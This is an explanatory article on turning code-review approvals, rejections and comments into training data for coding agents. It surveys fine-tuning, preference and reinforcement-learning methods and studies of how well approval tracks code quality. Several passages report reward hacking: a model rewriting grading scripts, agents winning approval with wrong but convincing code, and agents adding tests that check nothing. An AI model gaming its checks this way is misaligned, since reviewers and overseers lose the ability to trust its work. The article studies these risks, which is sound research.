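# Code review feedback as a training signal for coding agents, and the risk of optimising for reviewer approval

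## What is code review, and how can its verdicts reach an agent's training?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it is merged into the shared code. On GitHub, where many teams keep their code, the author submits the change as a pull request, a page that shows the edited lines and has space for discussion. Reviewers can comment on particular lines and then submit one of three decisions: "Comment" gives feedback without a verdict, "Approve" means the reviewer considers the change ready to merge, and "Request changes" means the author should address something first. A project's administrators can require approvals before anything is merged.

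*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research to describe contemporary code reviews as brief discussions with few reviewers and rapid approvals.

Many pull requests now come from coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that reads a code repository, edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Products such as Devin, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code can open pull requests on a user's behalf. People merge these pull requests, close them, argue with them or click a thumbs-down. Any record that a reviewer or user accepted or rejected an agent's output is an approval signal, and a company that collects enough of these signals can train the next version of its agent to win more approval. This is attractive because developers show what they want in the course of their ordinary work, but approval only partly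 matches code quality.

### From task to merge

Suppose a billing program prints the wrong date on invoices for customers abroad, and a developer hands the bug report to Copilot, GitHub's agent. In the workflow GitHub describes, the agent opens a draft pull request, pushes its edits there as it works, and can run the project's tests. When it has finished, it writes a title and description and tags the developer for review.

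She reads the edited lines, and her reactions from here on leave records. She can click thumbs up or thumbs down on the pull request. After a thumbs-down, she can also pick a reason and write a comment. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, this feedback helps improve the product's quality. She can also submit one of the three review decisions, or write that the fix covers invoices but not credit notes and ask the agent to try again. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced that the agent acts only on comments that mention it by name and come from someone with write access to the repository. Other comments stay in the timeline for people to read.

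The agent then pushes a revision, and the exchange may repeat several times. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The developer may also lose patience and push the missing lines herself. Her commit is recorded but easy to overlook, because the pull request merges just as it would have if the agent had got everything right. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 merged agent pull requests by hand and found reviewers' own commits in 28 of them.

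Finally, someone merges the pull request or closes it unmerged, which leaves the most visible record. If the project requires approvals, a second person has to approve the change first, because the developer who asked for it cannot. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* gives independent review as the reason for this rule. If, three months later, a customer in Auckland complains about a date, the complaint will produce a new bug report, but the approval on the old pull request will still stand.

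### Who reacts, and what they have looked at

Most people take "code review" to mean review by a colleague or a maintainer (someone responsible for an open-source project), who can see the whole change and will have to work with the code afterwards. This kind of review is rarer for agent pull requests than one might expect. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 of them in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, the site's mark of popularity, and found no recorded review on 61%. Of those that were reviewed, 59% had reviews only from AI tools, 31% from both AI tools and people, and 10% from people alone.

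The missing reviews probably have more to do with the projects than with the agents. In repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the people's. Of the pull requests that were reviewed in those repositories, 8% of the agents' and 25% of the people's had only human reviewers. Not every human comment is a judgement. Across the full set of agent pull requests, Duma and colleagues classed 28% of the human comments as instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check.

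A much simpler form of feedback comes from the code editor, where a developer accepts or ignores suggestions while typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model in the editor Cursor that predicts the user's next edit, which the user can accept by pressing Tab. The model was handling over 400 million requests a day, though each response carries little information. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a code-completion model on live users, logs a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab and as rejected if the user edits something else or lets ten seconds pass. A developer who is still considering a suggestion after ten seconds is therefore logged as having rejected it.

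Users also judge an agent's work by rating it or replying to it. Replies such as "Thanks, now do the same for credit notes" and "no, put that back" imply a verdict, but somebody has to interpret them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* that explicit ratings may reflect surface impressions or accidental clicks, and that users may discover bugs only later.

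The remaining source is an automated reviewer, another language model that reads the change. GitHub's version always leaves a "Comment" review, so it can't supply a required approval or block a merge. A developer can still pass its comments to the coding agent with a "Fix with Copilot" button, and users can rate them. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) uses the term "closed-loop AI review" for cases where AI agents both write and review a pull request. The paper adds that people may have reviewed the same pull requests without appearing in its data.

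### How a reaction becomes a lesson

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers that determine its behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of good work and adjust the weights to make it more likely to produce each successive piece of the same text. The examples could be code changes that reviewers approved.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts. Each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) contrasts fine-tuning on examples, which gives the model particular responses to copy, with training on human preferences, where it learns which responses are better and which to avoid.

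The reward for coding agents usually comes from tests, small programs that run the code and check the result. For example, in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) gave an openly available model thousands of real bug reports, each with a copy of the repository and a set of tests. The model made ten attempts at each, and they fine-tuned it on the 6,548 attempts that passed. This raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, from 11% to 20%. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 39%, using a reward of 1 for a patch that passed the tests and 0 for one that failed, minus a penalty for taking too many steps.

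Reviewer approval cannot simply replace the tests in that procedure. A computer can run the tests on ten attempts at each of thousands of problems, but no team of reviewers could read that much code. Reviewers also disagree with one another, whereas Golubev and colleagues discarded tasks whose tests gave different results on repeated runs. Verdicts are scarce in ordinary use, too. Wang and colleagues split a large collection of real conversations with agents into 151,837 pieces of work, each running from a user's request to the agent's statement that it had finished. They could link only 6% of these to a pull request that somebody had merged or declined to merge.

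One way round the shortage is to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human judgements, and to use its score as the reward. It can score as many attempts as the training needs. Wang and colleagues built a similar model, a critic, which scores how likely an agent's work is to have succeeded. Other methods turn approvals and comments into training data without a separate model.

Tests are a more convenient training signal than reviewer approval, but they check only what somebody thought to write a test for. A patch can pass all of them and still be unreadable, solve the problem in the wrong place, or touch twenty files where two would do. Wang and colleagues argue that success in real use also depends on whether a change is reviewable and maintainable, and above all on whether it saves the user work. A good reviewer notices some of this, so approval carries information that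 a test suite lacks, and there is a serious case for training on it.

Test results and reviewer approval are both proxy rewards, meaning measurable stand-ins for what the developers want. Lambert calls the reward in training on human feedback "at best a proxy objective". Any proxy reward can lead to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. *Countdown-Code* (2026) recounts work in which an OpenAI reasoning model with access to the test files learned to rewrite the grading scripts. An agent rewarded for approval does not need to tamper with the grading, because it can earn the reward with wrong code that the reviewer thinks is right.

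*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) attributes a precise definition to Skalse and colleagues, who call a proxy unhackable if raising the average proxy reward can never lower the average true reward. Reviewer approval would meet that standard only if no change in an agent's behaviour could win more approvals while making the code worse, and it is hard to see how human reviewers could guarantee that. A hackable proxy may still be useful for a while, but training can go too far, so that the proxy keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. This is called over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a rising proxy score with falling independently assessed quality as its warning sign. This sign misses some cases of reward hacking, since an exploit can be present from the start or can raise the score without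 changing quality.

### Revising one change, or retraining the agent

The developer's remark about credit notes can have two quite different effects. In the first, the remark becomes part of the text the agent reads, and the agent rewrites the patch. The agent's weights don't change, so it may well make the same mistake on the next task unless someone saves the remark in its instructions. A careless approval at this stage leads to one bad merge.

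In the second case, the reviewer's remark or the eventual merge is added to a large training set and changes the agent's weights. This affects every later task, including tasks in projects whose developers had no part in the feedback. Individual reviewers' mistakes matter less here because they partly cancel out, but mistakes that reviewers share do not. If reviewers tend to miss a certain kind of fault, training on their verdicts will not discourage it, and if the faulty version also looks tidier, training will favour it.

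Whether a given reaction reaches training depends on the company and on the user's settings. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April 2026 the company would train its models on interaction data from individual Copilot plans unless users opted out, and that business and enterprise plans were not affected. The data GitHub says it may collect include thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and outputs the user accepted or modified, but the list does not mention merges or review decisions on pull requests. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version of its agent as often as every five hours.

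The risk examined here arises mainly in training, but revision carries some risk too. In an experiment in an appendix to *SpecBench* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote the same code to raise an automatically computed score. The share of cases showing reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Because the score was automatic, the experiment provides little evidence about human reviewers. It more closely resembles an agent revising its code until an automated reviewer has no more complaints.

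In the invoice bug example, the reviewer sees the edited lines, the agent's description of them and the passing tests. She does not see the nightly job that calls the same date function and expects the old behaviour, the malformed input an attacker might send, or the colleague who will have to change the code in two years. A careful reviewer would look for some of this. But her approval covers only what she saw, and the code's correctness, security and maintainability depend partly on the rest. The central question is what happens to the unseen part when training rewards an agent many thousands of times for approval alone.

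## How are approvals, rejections and comments turned into training data?

If the developer in the invoice example requests changes to the agent's first patch, commenting "This misses credit notes," and merges the second, the exchange produces two patches, two verdicts and a comment. A company can train the next version of the agent to copy the merged patch, train it to prefer the second patch to the first, use each verdict as a reward, or treat the comment as a correction. The choice affects how much of the developer's judgement the agent learns and how easily it can win approval in ways she never intended.

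### Copying accepted work

The simplest method keeps accepted work and discards everything else. Here it would keep one record:

```
prompt:  the bug report and the code before the change
target:  the second patch
```

Training lowers a number called the loss, here −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes exactly the target y when given the prompt x. The loss is small when the model already tends to write the approved patch. The record includes neither the first patch nor the comment, so nothing in it shows that leaving out credit notes was a mistake.

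The accepted work can also come from people. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds training examples from human-written pull requests on GitHub. Of the 16.4 million pull requests collected from 274,000 repositories, 38% changed no core source file, 25% appeared to come from bots, and 24.5% had been neither merged nor approved. Many failed more than one check, and fewer than one in five passed them all. The researchers also excluded every repository that supplies problems to SWE-bench, the benchmark they planned to test on.

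The researchers rewrote each remaining change as search-and-replace blocks. Each block contains just enough of the old code to identify one place in the file, followed by the new code to replace it. The usual format for changes, the diff, relies on line numbers, which language models easily get wrong. The researchers applied the blocks to the old code and discarded any example that did not reproduce the merged code exactly. They also added the text of any linked issue, since developers often cite an issue number instead of describing the problem again. At this point they had 3.05 million examples. They then dropped changes that touched more than five core files, applied length limits and took at most 2,000 pull requests from any one repository, leaving 2.02 million examples.

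Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available model, solved 30.6% of SWE-bench Verified after training on these examples and then fine-tuning to find the right file, find the right lines and write the patch. It solved 17.6% with the fine-tuning alone, and 20.4% with a similarly large set of pull requests prepared in an older way. In a Python-only comparison, going back to diffs cut the score from 27.8% to 24.4%, and leaving out the linked issues cut it to 25.7%. The pull-request training also helped an agent that ran commands over many turns, which solved 24.7% with the training and 19.5% without it.

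Merged pull requests are therefore useful training material when carefully prepared. It is less clear how much the merge itself contributes, because none of the differences Zhu and colleagues list between their data and the older kind involves merge status.

Merged work also doesn't show which files a developer looked at and rightly left alone. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) found in early experiments for *SWE-RL*, a Meta project that also trained on merged pull requests, that their model edited every file in its prompt, so they added relevant files that needed no edits. Zhu and colleagues added files and passages that another model had wrongly picked out, and trained their model to leave them unchanged. This raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 27.4% to 30.6%.

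### Comparing accepted and rejected versions

Rejected patches can supply such examples directly. A record for this method holds both versions:

```
prompt:    the bug report and the code before the change
chosen:    the second patch
rejected:  the first patch
```

A reward model usually learns from pairs like this through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts two scores into the probability that one option beats the other. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for patch y on task x, the predicted probability that the reviewer prefers the chosen patch y₊ to the rejected patch y₋ is σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is then

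loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen patch is one point ahead, the probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. Adding ten points to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference between the scores. A high score therefore means that a patch resembles the ones reviewers preferred to the alternatives they saw, which might all have been wrong.

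Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model and adjusts the agent on the pairs themselves. *RbtAct* (2026), which uses DPO to train a model that writes review comments, gives the loss as

loss = −log σ(β(Δ(y₊) − Δ(y₋))), where Δ(y) = log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)

π is the model being trained, and π₀ is a frozen copy made before training began. Δ(y) is therefore how much training has changed the log-probability of patch y, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap between the two patches' Δ values. At the start, both values are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the second invoice patch by 2 and lowered that of the first by 3, the gap is 5 and the loss has dropped to 0.47.

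The loss would be just as low if the merged patch had become less likely by 1 and the rejected patch less likely by 6. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making the model less likely to produce the merged patch. *RbtAct* adds a small amount of the ordinary copying loss on the chosen text, which helps counteract this.

DPO is convenient for review data because it doesn't require running the code. *RAPO-Sol* (2026), which trains a model to write smart contracts in the language Solidity, uses DPO partly to avoid rebuilding every sample as a working project. The drawback is that the pairs are fixed. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes DPO as purely offline, meaning that the model learns from stored comparisons without making new attempts. The agent's typical mistakes change during training, but the stored pairs still show the old ones. Reinforcement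 learning avoids this by using on-policy data, which is generated by the current version of the model.

Good pairs can also be hard to find, because a merged pull request often has no rejected alternative, and a revision may reflect a new request more than a fault in the first patch. One answer is KTO, which needs only single outputs labelled desirable or undesirable, as *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) explains. A merged or rejected pull request would fit that format on its own.

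Preference pairs can also be generated artificially. *Mellum* (2025) describes a code-completion model whose developers sampled several completions for the same input and had a language model sort them into good and bad. They wanted to stop the model from writing verbose, hard-to-read code and empty placeholder functions, as an earlier version had done. Training on these pairs made the model's code more compact, but the preferences came from another model, not from users.

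### Using the verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the invoice exchange produces a record for each patch. The first looks like this:

```
prompt:   the bug report and the code before the change
attempt:  everything the agent wrote and ran, ending in the first patch
reward:   0
```

The second record holds the revision, with a reward of 1. That reward means little on its own, since the task might be so easy that every attempt earns it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, therefore has the model make several attempts at the same task and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward to get its advantage. If one attempt in four wins approval, the average is 0.25, so the approved attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. Training then makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages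 less likely. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) that if all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

The version of GRPO in *SWE-RL* has two brakes. For an attempt with advantage A, training tries to raise

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − β × KL

Here ρ is the probability of the attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. The clip function limits ρ to a narrow band around 1, so no single attempt can change the model very much in one update. KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalised. Clipping and the KL penalty slow the model's changes whether or not the reward is a good one.

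A developer normally gives one verdict on one patch, so there are no verdicts on other patches for the same task to compare it with. A company can use a reward model or an automated reviewer to supply them. In 2025, Wei and colleagues instead used merged pull requests as reference solutions. They gathered about 11 million pull requests and selected ones that fixed a bug described in a linked issue. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt in the wrong format scored −1, and any other attempt scored from 0 to 1 depending on how similar its patch was to the merged one.

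A standard Python function calculated the similarity. It finds the stretches of text that two patches share, doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the patches' combined length. A wrong patch can therefore score higher than a correct one. Suppose the merged fix for the invoice bug is `format_date(d, customer.tz)`, which uses the customer's time zone. An attempt that writes `format_date(d, company.tz)` still uses the wrong time zone but scores 0.83. An attempt that fixes the bug by calling an existing function, `customer.localise(d)`, scores only 0.43. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage correct solutions that differ from the human one, because it compares text and not meaning.

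Even so, the training improved the model. With the right files already in the prompt and one attempt per problem, it repaired 34.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 29.6% for a version trained by supervised fine-tuning. Their headline figure of 41.0% came from generating 500 patches per problem and using tests to help choose among them. They also tried a stricter reward of 1 for an exact match with the merged patch and 0 for anything else. The average reward stayed near zero throughout because there are many ways to fix most bugs. The looser reward taught the model more because it gave partial credit, but this also lets a wrong patch score well if it is nearly identical to the merged one.

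Replies in conversation have to be turned into scores before they can serve as rewards. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model to read each of the agent's actions together with whatever came next. The model votes several times on each action, with +1 for good, −1 for bad and 0 for unclear, and the majority vote becomes the reward. A reply such as "That worked" counts in the agent's favour, and a user having to ask again counts against it.

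Companies can also mix several rewards. Cursor trains its coding agent on simulated sessions, separately from its live training on users' responses. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for correct and succinct code, further rewards for coding style and communication, and a penalty for leaving to-do lists unfinished. The company added some of these during training, for example when the model began to leave long stretches of its reasoning in code comments.

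Many versions of GRPO divide each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group, a step that matters more when different rewards are combined. Cursor left it out because it greatly magnifies small differences when all the attempts are equally correct. Two correct attempts with rewards of 0.50 and 0.52 would get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if one had failed and the other had succeeded. If the extra 0.02 came from a tidier summary, training would reinforce tidier summaries as strongly as working code.

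### Using the comment as a correction

A reward of 0 for the first invoice patch gives no hint that credit notes were the problem. The developer's comment does, and a fourth kind of record keeps it:

```
prompt:    the bug report and the code before the change
attempt:   the first patch
feedback:  "This misses credit notes."
```

One way to use the record is to show the model its patch and the reviewer's comment, have it revise the patch, and then train it to write something like the improved version on its first attempt. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses the model with the critique in its prompt as the teacher and the same model without the critique as the student. After training, the student should need the critique less often.

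Hübotter and colleagues don't ask for a second attempt at all. They keep the original text and recalculate the probability of each token, the small units in which a language model writes, with the feedback added to the prompt. The advantage of a token is

log(probability with the feedback ÷ probability without it)

If the model originally gave a token a probability of 0.8 and would give it 0.1 after reading the feedback, the advantage is −2.1, and training makes that token less likely. A token that the feedback doesn't affect gets an advantage near zero. In one of the paper's examples, a model had to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Most tokens in the answer kept roughly the same probability, and the change was concentrated in the few that had caused the error.

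On competitive programming problems, this method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many attempts. However, the feedback in that experiment consisted of error messages and failed tests, which are more reliable than review comments. A model that learns to follow a mistaken comment will repeat the reviewer's mistake.

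Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a similar technique in a commercial coding agent. Suppose the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found", and continues successfully for hundreds more tool calls. The error barely affects the final reward. To correct it, Cursor inserts a short hint, such as a reminder of the available tools, at that point in the session. With the hint, the model gives a lower probability to the missing tool and a higher one to a valid replacement. Cursor then removes the hint and trains the model to match those new probabilities, for that turn only. The model is also still trained on the usual reward for the whole session.

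Cursor used these hints for coding style, the agent's communication and mistakes with tools. The post describes Cursor constructing the hints itself, but similar hints could perhaps come from review comments, since reviewers often comment on the same things. The post gives no measurement of how much the hints contributed to the finished model.

*OpenClaw-RL* comes closer to learning from what users write. The model that scores each reply also decides whether it contains a usable correction. "You should have checked the file first" contains one, so the model condenses it into a hint, which the system uses in training much as Cursor does. "Thanks, looks good" contributes only a score. The total loss is a weighted sum of the losses from scores and hints, because hints are more informative than scores but rarer. Poor hints can make training unstable, so when there are several candidates, the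 system picks the one that changes the agent's likely next words the least. In the main tests, the agent adapted to a user's preferences in about ten sessions, but the users were simulated.

Hint-based training can also teach the wrong lesson. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) shows mathematically that the sum of the token advantages over a response measures how strongly the response is associated with the feedback. A response can raise that sum by addressing the particular task, or by using a generic feature that is associated with the feedback on any task. If reviewers often ask for more tests, for example, an agent might learn to add a test file to every pull request, whether or not the tests check anything. To counter this, the paper penalises responses that would still be likely if the task were different.

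### Which step earned the rejection?

The agent may have taken two hundred steps to produce the first invoice patch. It sensibly found the date function, edited the file and ran the tests. Its mistake was not looking for other code that printed dates. The rejection applies to all the steps, including the good ones. Working out which steps led to the rejection is called credit assignment.

Training usually gives every step of an attempt the same credit, without working out which steps led to the result. *My FAULT* (2026) notes that GRPO does this, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, still calls a final reward spread over the whole attempt "the workhorse". Cursor also gave every step the same credit when training Composer 2, including the summaries that the agent writes to itself when a session gets too long for its context window.

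This crude method can work because errors average out. If finding the date function helps, it will appear in more successful attempts than failed ones, and over thousands of attempts it will gain more credit than it loses. But this takes a lot of data, and reviewer verdicts are scarce. Until there is enough data, training may suppress useful actions merely because they occurred in failed attempts, as *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) warns. *SWE-MILE* (2026) notes that rewarding the final patch also makes it hard to spot wasted steps in successful attempts. When the reward is approval, a step that only makes the patch look more convincing gets the same credit as the step that fixed the bug.

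Some researchers have another model decide which steps led to a result. In *DRACO* (2026), a language model receives the list of steps and the results of a graded checklist, and names the steps responsible for each pass or fail. A step counts as responsible if changing or removing it would have changed the result. The method in *My FAULT* relies on the model's diagnosis of its own failures and puts most of the penalty on a few steps. In a test on 300 failed attempts, the most heavily penalised step matched the decisive error chosen by an independent language model in only 82. The method's ranking of the steps was still well above chance, and the independent model's choices may also have been wrong.

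A patch can also get the wrong label because of what happened to another patch. The invoice pull request ended in a merge, so a poorly designed data pipeline might mark both of its patches as successes. *FC-SWE* (2026) addresses a similar problem in coding tasks that allow a new attempt after a failure. If the first patch fails the tests and the second passes, the first gets a reward of 0 and the second gets 1. Giving both a 1 would reward the failed patch, and dropping the first would remove the contrast that makes the second informative. Each attempt in *FC-SWE* starts from the original code, whereas in code review the second patch usually builds on the first, so some approved lines may come from the version the reviewer rejected.

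### From pull requests to segments

The critic built by Wang and colleagues is the most detailed attempt among these to sort out such problems in real use. They drew on 38,241 conversations with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and arranged the data in three levels: pull requests, the commits (saved batches of edits) that make them up, and the segments that those commits come from. A segment is the agent's work on one request. The researchers used records of the agent's commands to match commits to segments, and left a segment unlabelled if the match was doubtful.

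A merge gives the same label to every segment behind the pull request. To judge segments separately, Wang and colleagues calculated a code survival score:

survival = lines from the segment's commits that remain in the merged diff ÷ all lines those commits added or changed

If the first invoice segment added 40 lines and the revision replaced 10 of them, the segment's survival is 0.75. If all 12 lines from the second segment remained, that segment's survival is 1. Both segments would get a merge label of 1. Survival is measured only up to the merge, so it doesn't show whether the code lasted for months in production, and a bug that nobody noticed before the merge scores as well as correct code.

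Only 4% of the segments had a survival score, and 6% had a merge label. To use the rest, the researchers had a language model check every segment for 24 features. Thirteen concern the agent's faults, such as insufficient testing or unrequested additions. Nine concern the user's next message, such as a complaint or a request to undo the work, and two concern technical breakdowns. The model had no information about whether the code had been merged.

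The agent's faults predicted failure much better on benchmarks than in real use. On SWE-bench, attempts with an incomplete implementation passed the tests 21 percentage points less often than other attempts. In the real-world data, an incomplete implementation was not clearly linked to the outcome. Segments with unrequested additions did 4 points better than others, and those with risky unapproved actions did 5 points better. Perhaps reviewers overlooked these faults or didn't mind them. The faults may also be more common in large tasks whose code people were keen to keep, or the labelling model may have flagged them wrongly. A request to remove or revert the work was a much clearer sign of trouble, with a drop of 13 points.

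Wang and colleagues then trained a small language model as the critic to predict both the outcomes and the 24 features. They measured it by AUC, the probability that the critic scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. They also had the critic choose one of eight attempts at each of 148 SWE-bench problems with both successful and failed attempts. Choosing at random solved 57.9% of the problems.

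| What the critic trained on | AUC for predicting merges | AUC for predicting survival | Problems solved, merge critic | Problems solved, survival critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | 0.48 | 0.45 | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| Real outcomes added, without the 24 features | 0.64 | 0.65 | 57.1% | 63.6% |
| Real outcomes and the 24 features | 0.58 | 0.69 | 72.1% | 73.8% |

A critic trained only on benchmarks predicted which code people would merge or keep no better than chance. This is good evidence that passing tests and satisfying developers are different things, though it is limited to what this critic could detect.

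Wang and colleagues cite the survival critic's 0.69, against the merge critic's 0.58, as a reason to prefer survival as a training signal. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they tested each critic on its own target, and merges may be harder to predict from a record of the agent's work. Without the 24 features, the two critics almost tied. The 0.69 also comes from the best of three ways of using the survival score, and the other two reached only 0.51 and 0.54. In a fairer comparison, the critics chose among attempts at the same benchmark problems, and with the features the survival critic led by only two or three problems.

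The last experiment used the critic to choose training data for an agent. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-Coder-30B on three equal-sized sets of real segments and tested each copy on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The original model solved 46.6% of the problems. The copy trained on random segments solved 46.2%, the one trained on segments the critic rated highly solved 47.8%, and the one trained on segments with a survival score of exactly 1 solved 50.4%.

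The model trained on the critic's choices therefore solved only six more problems than the original model, which could easily be chance. The model trained on fully surviving code solved nineteen more, which is more encouraging, but part of that gain may have nothing to do with approval. A segment can have a survival score only if it led to a traceable commit, whereas the random set came from all segments, including those where the agent may have committed nothing. A fairer test would compare fully surviving code with other committed code. SWE-bench also scores an agent by running tests, so the experiment can't show whether developers would have found the new agent's code easier to review or maintain.

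## How much does an approval or a rejection say about the code?

Training on reviewers' verdicts makes sense only if approved code is, on average, better than rejected code. The verdicts should also provide information that running the tests would not. Both seem partly true, but developers close pull requests for many reasons unrelated to the code, and they approve code with faults they haven't noticed.

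### What reviewers find that tests miss

In the open-source project Phoenix, an agent changed some documentation about evaluating tables of data. A reviewer pointed out that people more commonly used a different function, `async_evaluate_dataframe`, which was defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. The tests would have passed either way. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 comments that people had left on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The share that referred to such code is probably higher, because Farrag's program recognised only code mentioned by name, and missed some of that.

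Reviewers of human-written code also comment mostly on things that tests don't check. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, cite an earlier finding that 77% of the issues reviewers raised concerned how easy the code would be to understand and change, while 23% concerned what it did. The pattern looks similar for agents. Peralta and colleagues found that when reviewers stepped in before merging an agent's pull request, they commonly dealt with missing tests, the setup of automated checks or the project's conventions, and less often with the core of the change.

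### When maintainers review code that passed the tests

The best measurement of this difference is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch or request changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

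METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, though on average they rated the human patches 90% of the way to being ready. Their frequent disagreement with their own projects' past decisions suggests that a single verdict is quite noisy, even from an expert who has read the code.

To allow for this noise, METR divided the maintainers' approval rates by 0.68. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 problems out of 100, and the maintainers would merge 24 of its patches. The gap is 36 percentage points. Dividing 24 by 0.68 gives about 35, so the gap falls to 25 points. In the study, the average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

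The adjustment could be too large or too small. If some of the human patches really fell short of current standards, dividing by 0.68 makes the agents look better than they were. If the maintainers recognised patches that their projects had already merged, they may have approved too many, which would make the adjustment too small. Neither problem seems likely to explain a gap of this size.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's standards, while others passed the tests but broke other code or didn't properly fix the bug. The problems varied between models. Claude Opus 4 won few more approvals than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many fewer of its patches failed the tests and many more were rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the best Anthropic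 model, but its code quality was much weaker, which a training signal based only on tests would have missed.

METR also checked whether the tests rejected good patches. The maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one problem. The sample wasn't random, but it suggests that the tests erred mostly by being too lenient.

The exact numbers should be treated cautiously for several reasons. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, so we can't tell whether the project or the person was stricter. The bugs were old, and the maintainers couldn't run the usual automated checks. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. But the agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which human contributors normally do. METR therefore doesn't claim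 that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, and newer models may do better.

The study strengthens the case for training on approval. However, METR paid the maintainers by the hour to review every patch, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. A company that collects verdicts from ordinary pull requests gets much less careful judgements.

### What a rejection can mean

In the invoice example, the developer explained what was wrong with the first patch, but most people who close a pull request give no explanation. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people. Nobody had explained the decision in 67.9% of them. The figure was 69.0% for agents and 62.4% for people, so contempt for AI isn't the main reason rejections go unexplained.

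Most rejections with a known reason were not about code quality. In 9.2% of the agents' rejected pull requests, the project or the contributor had chosen another solution. Another 7.5% were closed for inactivity, mostly by Devin, which automatically closes its own pull requests after a week without activity. In 2.9%, someone had only wanted to see what the agent would do. Only six pull requests (1.1%) were rejected because they introduced bugs or broke compatibility. Some of the unexplained rejections may also have been for bugs, but a training pipeline cannot identify which ones.

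Reviewers gave size as the reason for rejecting eight of the agents' pull requests, and distrust of AI as the reason for rejecting one, which the project's owner labelled "SLOP". Nakashima and colleagues list both among seven reasons that appeared only for agents. But only 41 of the rejections of people's pull requests came with a reason, so a rare reason might well be missing from them by chance.

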